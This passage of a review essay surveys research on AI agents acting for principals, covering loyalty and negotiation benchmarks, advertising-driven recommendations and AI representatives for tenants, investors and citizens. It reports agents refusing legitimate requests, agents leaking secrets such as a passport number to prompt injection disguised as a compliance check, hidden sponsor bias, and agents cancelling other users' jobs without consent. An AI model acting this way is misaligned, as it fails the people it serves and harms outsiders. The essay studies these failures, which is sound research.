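Li and Shi tested 13 leading AI systems on 36 of the situations, with three sets of instructions and five repetitions. Another language model played the other party, and further models judged the results. Nine systems, including versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, failed the principal in fewer than 20 per cent of conversations. Another failed in 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini in 54 per cent, GPT-5 in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent.

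The three worst systems leaked secrets in only 3 per cent of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67 per cent, while the figures for the best nine were 12 and 14 per cent. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the worst three as the most loyal, so a loyalty test needs both measures. Newer models have since replaced several of these systems, so the ranking has probably changed. Li and Shi did not test the same systems on ordinary requests with no third party, so they cannot tell whether the third party's presence caused the refusals.

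*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested agents in negotiations over things like refunds, hospital bills and rental deposits. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, pairs each of 252 situations with seven tactics, such as a very low first offer or a false deadline, for 1,764 scenarios. The other side follows a fixed program that exploits whatever the agent reveals, so every agent faces the same opponent. A simulated principal sets a limit on acceptable terms, requires the agent to ask before taking certain steps, and sometimes tightens the limit halfway through. To succeed, an agent must reach the right outcome without accepting terms worse than the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information.

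The 17 models tested succeeded in 6 to 75 per cent of scenarios. A simple program that followed careful rules succeeded in 92 per cent, so most of the tasks were possible. The models breached at least one duty in 48 per cent of the agreements they reached. A company that judged its agents by how many deals they closed would have counted all of these agreements as successes.

Liu could also measure how much a disclosure loses the principal. The careful program won, on average, 70 per cent of the possible gain between its principal's limit and the best deal available. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the program won nothing, because the other side offered exactly that amount. The best-performing model made this mistake in a dispute with a broadband company. The company had offered a $140 credit, the model said its client would need at least $145, and she got $145.

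The most effective tactic was prompt injection, in which the other side's message contains a hidden instruction to the AI system. One model disclosed its client's passport number in response to a fake compliance check. Injection raised the share of conversations with a breach by 16 percentage points, whereas false deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference. Human negotiators have some weaknesses that these systems lack, but few would follow an instruction from the other side because it was presented as a compliance check.

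Liu tested only models that anyone can download, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept short, against an opponent harsher than most. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to the strongest agents now on sale. But agents given real tools have failed in similar ways. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which agents released 124 emails, some with bank details and medical records, after someone who was not their owner said the request was urgent.

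### The trade-off between leaking and refusing

Li and Shi tried two ways of making agents more loyal. The first was a set of seven written rules, such as treating the other party as a stranger whose claims nobody can check, and declining without saying what the secret is about. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent in a single run. They didn't help the systems that already refused too much, and GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44 to 76 per cent.

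The second method was distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The larger model had the seven rules in its instructions, and the smaller one was meant to behave the same way without them. One judge found that failures fell from about 48 to 39 out of 108 conversations, but a second found no significant change.

Li and Shi concluded that both methods moved systems along a frontier, making them leak less but refuse more legitimate requests, or the reverse. More rounds of training, more data and a different training method all failed to move systems past the frontier, to a combination of leak and refusal rates that no earlier system could match. Li and Shi take this as evidence of a structural limit.

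Later work makes the limit look less firm. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reply on behalf of a principal while an opposing model, which has no access to the principal's secrets, tries to infer them from the reply. The reward is U − 0.5L, where U is how far the reply advances the principal's task and L is the share of the secrets it gives away, weighted by how damaging each one is. Both run from 0 to 1.

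Suppose a tenant's agent has three secrets, with weights of 3 for her maximum budget, 2 for her moving date and 1 for her current rent. A reply that fully advances her task but reveals the budget has L = 3/6 and scores 0.75. The same reply without the budget scores 1. A flat refusal reveals nothing but scores 0 because it doesn't advance the task. This discourages blanket refusal, but a reply that fully advanced the task while revealing all three secrets would score 0.5, higher than a refusal, even though some tenants would prefer the refusal.

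In Huang and colleagues' own tests, leakage by Llama-3.1-8B fell from 37 to 6 per cent, while its score for advancing the task rose from 58 to 63. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 per cent and GPT-5.5 leaked 19 per cent. Most of the improvement remained when a different model played the opponent. Another model leaked 23 percentage points more when Huang and colleagues removed the opponent's guessing from its training, so practice against an opponent seems to matter.

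They also ran one of their models on PrincipalBench. The table compares it with Li and Shi's distilled models, using single runs of the same 108 conversations.

| Model | Leaked | Refused a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, distilled once | 12.0% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled once | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled three times | 6.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by Huang and colleagues | 10.2% | 11.1% |

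Huang and colleagues' model refuses less and leaks less than the distilled Qwen model despite being half the size, so the Qwen model's scores were not the best achievable. Compared with the Llama model after three rounds, it refuses less but leaks more, which is the familiar trade-off. Better training can apparently improve both scores at once, but nobody has brought both close to zero.

Part of the trade-off between discretion and helpfulness may come from confusion about who is speaking. Li and Shi's rules sometimes made an agent treat its own principal as a suspicious stranger, and in a small test it refused the principal's reasonable requests in 9 of 12 cases. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to 3, without making leaks more likely. A system that always knew who its principal was, as human assistants usually do, might face the trade-off less often.

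Loyalty can also conflict with honesty to outsiders. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training an earlier Claude model to do business with hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Its successor, which did not have that training, was more honest but easier to scam. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each of their models before and after training. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent, and training did not clearly increase the rate. But they excluded situations where the law requires disclosure, so the tests do not show whether a seller's agent would tell a buyer what the seller must legally disclose.

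### Assistants that earn money from advertising

In all these tests the threat to the principal comes from outside. Advertising creates a different problem, because the company that runs the assistant may gain from giving the user worse advice. OpenAI began piloting adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the adverts were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the main companies' stated policies as of May. Under these policies, ChatGPT's adverts may appear below answers on its free and cheapest plans, and Perplexity states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

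An advert below an answer is fairly easy to recognise, but it would be harder to notice if the answer itself favoured a sponsor. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models with instructions of the kind an operator might write. Most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and some concealed the sponsorship or promoted payday loans when their instructions told them to. In one scenario, most models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after only a gentle nudge.

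Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* tested adding short requests to the user's message, including a request for a table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. So the models could evidently make a fair comparison when asked. But this protects only people who suspect a problem and know what to type, and the operator could change its instructions in response.

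These experiments show that models will usually follow an operator's instruction to favour a sponsor, but not that OpenAI or any other company gives such an instruction. To find out, an auditor could ask the same questions from free and paid accounts, before and after a company signs an advertising deal, and compare the answers. The auditor would also need to see the training objectives, because a preference learned from advertising revenue would not appear in any written instruction. The simplest way to eliminate the conflict would be to keep advertising revenue out of the assistant's training and instructions.

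### Why one user is the easier case

The woman selling her car told the agent what she wanted, what to keep secret, and the lowest price she would accept. She can answer its questions, change her instructions halfway through, and say afterwards whether it served her well. The tests can classify an agent as loyal or disloyal because they measure its behavior against one person's instructions.

Suppose she owns the car with her brother, who won't sell for less than $14,000 and doesn't know that she would take $12,000. A buyer offers $13,000. The agent lets down the brother if it accepts and the sister if it refuses. It may also betray her confidence if it tells him why the offer is worth discussing. Training the agent to leak less or refuse less would not settle which of them it should obey. With only two principals, the agent can at least ask both for their informed consent.

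An AI company with millions of users has conflicts of interest among them, even if each conversation involves only one user. For example, a buyer and a seller may both be using the company's assistant. The company can keep each side's information confidential by using separate copies of the system, much as a firm can assign separate teams to two clients. But both copies are trained the same way, and the company has to decide how hard they should bargain, what they may leave unsaid and when they should warn the other side.

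## AI systems that represent many people at once

AI can represent a group in two ways. One system can serve everybody, as a trustee serves all the beneficiaries of a trust. Or each person can have an AI agent set up from their views, and the agents can negotiate or vote, much as lawyers for separate clients would. The brother and sister selling their car could share an agent or have one each. If they share, someone has to decide how the agent should weigh their wishes. Separate agents can each argue one side, but they need a rule for settling disagreements because the car still sells at one price or not at all.

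### Learning what several people want

In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at the start what that person values. It learns by watching what the person does, and the person gains from teaching it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, but each person cares only about their own, so a person can gain by misleading it.

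Suppose two flatmates share a heating system that averages the temperatures they choose during a trial week. One prefers 18°C and the other 22°C, so the average is 20°C if both choose honestly. But the second can raise the average to 22°C by choosing 26°C, and the first can respond by choosing a lower temperature. If they keep adjusting, they end up at opposite ends of a dial that runs from 10°C to 30°C. The average is then 20°C again, but their choices show almost nothing about the temperatures they prefer.

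Fickinger and colleagues show that the same trick works on a widely used family of learning methods, and that a computer can quickly find the false demonstration that most helps the person giving it. Choosing partly at random doesn't solve the problem, because a version of Gibbard's theorem covers that too. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to learn from Twitter users. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

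Their remedy is to make people live with the direct results of what they demonstrate. Exaggerating is less attractive if it means spending a week at 26°C. They prove that honesty is everyone's best strategy under any learning method if people care enough about these results relative to what the robot does later. A weaker incentive also helps. In an example with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when voters care equally about the direct results and the group's choice.

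This works only where people reveal their preferences through choices that have consequences for them. A tenant who just tells a system that street noise is unbearable loses nothing by exaggerating.

### Whose interests count

Kolt thinks alignment research has traditionally focused too narrowly on making one AI agent reliably pursue one person's goals. An agent that did this perfectly would also help a criminal, and even an honest user's agent could harm outsiders, for example by running an online shop that discriminates unfairly on price. Partly for these reasons, he argues for agents that serve a plurality of interests. He also points out that agency law already recognises agents with several principals.

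This argument conflates having several principals with having to respect people who are not one's principals. A solicitor who refuses to help a client commit fraud does not become the victim's solicitor. Likewise, an AI shopping agent could obey discrimination law and otherwise act for its user alone. If it instead weighed the user's interests against everyone else's, its loyalty to the user would be as hard to enforce as a duty to humanity.

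Kolt leaves open whether agents should serve their users, partly serve the companies that build them, or serve a more abstract purpose, so a designer has to choose.

### Six design steps for 1,000 tenants

Benthall and Shekman set out six steps for designing or auditing a fiduciary AI system, ordered so that each can inform the next. The table applies them to a hypothetical tenants' association that owes fiduciary duties to its members and uses an AI system to negotiate each year's repairs with the landlord of a 1,000-flat estate.

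| Step | What the law settles | What the designer or association must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Context: what is the system for? | The landlord's existing repair duties and the association's stated purpose | How to turn these into limits on the negotiation |
| Identification: who are the principals? | The members, as the association's rules define them | Whether to consider subtenants, children and future tenants |
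| Assessment: what are their interests? | Very little, as no "prudent tenant rule" exists | What evidence to use, and how much the future counts |
| Aggregation: how should it combine them? | No favouritism, and due regard for each tenant | The weights |
| Loyalty: does it act for them alone? | No commissions from builders and no leaking of confidences | How to train and test for this |
| Care: does it know enough? | The standard of a prudent agent in that role | What to assume when evidence is missing |

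Context comes first because it determines what is not negotiable. In England, for example, most landlords must keep a home's structure and heating in repair, so the system should not give up a boiler repair in exchange for new benches.

Assessing tenants' interests is harder. The system could study what tenants do, ask what they prefer or measure their well-being, but each method can mislead. A tenant who has never reported a fault may have a sound flat or may have given up on the landlord. The designer must also decide how to value future benefits. Insulation that saves a tenant £100 a year for 20 years is worth about £1,488 today if the system discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, but only £851 at 10 per cent. The system would therefore prefer insulation to redecorated stairwells worth £1,000 immediately at the lower rate, but not at the higher one. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument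 that a fiduciary may have to be more patient than the people it serves, which would suit a tenant who stays for decades better than one who leaves next year.

Suppose the landlord offers to pay for one improvement beyond its legal duties. Extra glazing would be worth £8,000 to each of 60 tenants beside a busy road, a total of £480,000. Faster lifts would be worth £700 to each of 700 tenants, a total of £490,000. Adding up the benefits favours the lifts, but the £10,000 margin is much smaller than the likely error in the estimates. A rule that put the worst-off tenants first would probably favour the glazing. Trustees could defend either choice under *Edge*, so the designer cannot choose between the rules using the duty of impartiality alone.

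To keep a system loyal, Benthall and Shekman recommend a general ban on conflicts of interest, plus specific rules such as collecting no more data than the task needs. The specific rules matter because training can go wrong. For example, a system rewarded for each repair it won might give up a new roof to get fifty dripping taps fixed.

The duty of care covers what the system assumes when it has little evidence, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. If 200 tenants never reply, the system might assume they are typical, although many may not have replied because they read little English. Benthall and Shekman single out inductive bias because designers often leave it at its default settings. Fiduciary law is least helpful to a designer for assessment and aggregation, where most of the tenants' disagreements would arise.

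### A platform for AI representatives

The association could instead give each tenant a representative. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way for political and social questions. A representative interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion for the user, who need not be present. Representatives can also draft joint statements. They all rank the drafts, and a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons picks the winner. When the paper appeared, the site had hosted 140 debates, and 159 representatives had contributed 2,404 opinions.

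The representatives' opinions were often alike. Opinions written from notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic, on a scale where 1 means near-identical content. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Neither longer notes nor letting users connect agents they ran elsewhere made opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that a model fills gaps in its notes with its own view. If a tenant's representative had notes on her draughty windows but not on her opinion of the lifts, it might give the model's opinion instead. Her neighbours' representatives might do the same, and a vote among them would then count the model's opinion hundreds of times.

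Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement and found that the statements most acceptable to users' representatives tended to be vague. This result is shaky because the judges were language models that sometimes disagreed widely. One judge preferred statements from the most specific method to those from a simple baseline in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other preferred them in 87 per cent.

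### How people rate their representatives

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans what they thought of being represented. Each person helped divide three budgets among AI safety priorities, using a different process each time. In one, they joined a discussion themselves. In another, an AI representative interviewed them and spoke for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI system, which wrote the policy alone. The other people in every process were imaginary, and AI agents played them or supplied their views.

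Participants gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, representatives 6.9 and the single system 6.1. They rated representatives about as fair as taking part in person. Representatives closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single system and direct discussion on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, but only about half of it on the 10-point scale. These ratings measure people's experience, so they don't show that the resulting budgets reflected people's views more accurately. They also don't cover the experience of losing an argument to another real person's representative, which happened to nobody in the study.

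Before involving real people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. An agent had more influence if it was told to write at length, cooperate less or state its preferred figures. Speaking later and running on a more persuasive model also helped. Exaggerating the figures worked less well than stating them honestly. Still, a tenant who knew how to instruct an agent could get more repairs than a neighbour with the same needs.

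### AI representatives for shareholders

Few investors choose a voting policy when their fund offers one. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to estimate how likely each investor is to support a proposal, based on their answers to questions. The fund would then weight each estimate by the size of the investment and add them up.

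Suppose three investors own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a fund, and the model estimates that they are 40, 90 and 80 per cent likely, respectively, to support a proposal. Weighted by ownership, support is 59 per cent. If the system first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, support is 40 per cent. A fund that followed the majority would therefore vote yes by the first method and no by the second. Fulay and colleagues allow for both methods.

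They also suggest that representatives could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study the question. Such a representative would act more like a trustee than a delegate, and an investor would struggle to prove its predictions wrong.

This proposal has no test results, but *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) offers some evidence that the predictions are feasible. Volunteers in Brazil chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than the assumption that people always side with the candidate of their own political camp. That assumption is fairly easy to beat, since many voters disagree with their own candidate about something.

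### How much to tell a representative

A representative's accuracy also depends on what its principal tells it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people who each decide how much to reveal to their representative. A representative given no information states a typical person's preference, while one given full information states its principal's. The group's decision is the average of the two stated preferences.

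Each person wants a result close to their own preference but also wants to avoid the effort of explaining it. In the paper's simulations, a person minimises (θ − T)² − β ln(1 − α), where θ is what they want, T is the result, α is the share of information they reveal, and β is how much effort explaining takes. The second term grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

In the flatmates example, suppose a typical person likes 20°C and β = 1. If one flatmate wants 18°C and the other 22°C, each reveals three-quarters of their preference. Their representatives ask for 18.5°C and 21.5°C, and the heating is set to 20°C, as it would be if both had stated their preferences in full. If both want 22°C, each relies partly on the other to make the case and reveals only half. Both representatives then ask for 21°C, so the flat is colder than either flatmate wants.

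Opponents therefore inform their representatives better than allies do. The tenants might all fail to mention a problem they share because each expects someone else to raise it. Chen and colleagues find that representatives can still be worthwhile when taking part in person is very burdensome. Their model lets people withhold information but not lie, so it leaves out the exaggeration that Fickinger and colleagues studied.

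### When separate agents share a resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two designs on the same tasks. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users compete for something limited: a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Either one agent serves all the users, or each user has their own agent and the agents can message one another. The table gives results for two Claude models.

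| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

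In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Many of the separate agents did nothing in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent when the computing budget had to serve sixteen users instead of four. In the group orders, somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the purchase, but it arrived in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent. These groups usually got more valuable work done, so high total output can hide disloyal treatment of individuals.

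Some of these problems were easy to fix. Giving the clinic's separate agents three instructions, including one to book an urgent patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the shared agent's. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value also let separate agents beat the shared one on the computing budget, except in the largest groups. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no lead agent where people's agents happen to meet.

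The comparison is strong evidence that separate agents coordinate badly by default. It is weaker evidence about representation, because the researchers had already decided how much each computing job or software change was worth. This gave the tasks right answers, which the shared agent was better at reaching. The choice between glazing and lifts has no right answer, and combining everyone's requests in one system would not create one.

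### Choosing a design for the tenants

Neither design is clearly more accurate. AI representatives can interview each tenant, but so can a shared system, as the one in the budget study did. Under both designs, the interview should cover the decision at hand, because general notes about a person leave the model too much to guess.

Misreporting is also a problem for both. An inspector can check whether a wall is damp, but not how much a tenant minds traffic noise. Tenants who have representatives can also gain influence through the instructions they give them. Gudiño-Rosero studies the further risk that someone will use prompt injection to amplify some views or suppress others.

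If every tenant has a representative, somebody can argue for the 60 who want glazing, but those 60 would still lose a vote to the 700 who want lifts. A shared system can protect a minority directly, but only if its designer gives the minority enough weight. The group-order results also suggest that an unusual request may be ignored even when the person making it has a representative.

Users seldom correct their representatives. Habermolt lets them edit anything their representative has written and emails them each week about something it did. Yet of 91 users whose representatives had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Correcting one opinion also doesn't change similar opinions the representative has already submitted elsewhere, so the more it submits, the more mistakes remain. In a shared system, a tenant could correct the facts about their own flat but would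 struggle to challenge the weights without seeing other tenants' private information. Asking tenants to confirm a short statement of their position before each negotiation would probably work better than inviting them to fix mistakes later.

Accountability is simpler with a shared system, because the association runs it and can keep one record of what the system considered. If a tenant with their own AI representative lost out, the cause might be a poor interview, another agent's interference or the voting rule, and a different company might be responsible for each. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that fiduciary responsibility for votes cast by AI is legally uncertain. Human lawyers offer protection partly because they are independent of one another and each can lose their licence. A thousand AI representatives built on the same model are not independent in this way, so a flaw in the model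 could harm all their principals at once.
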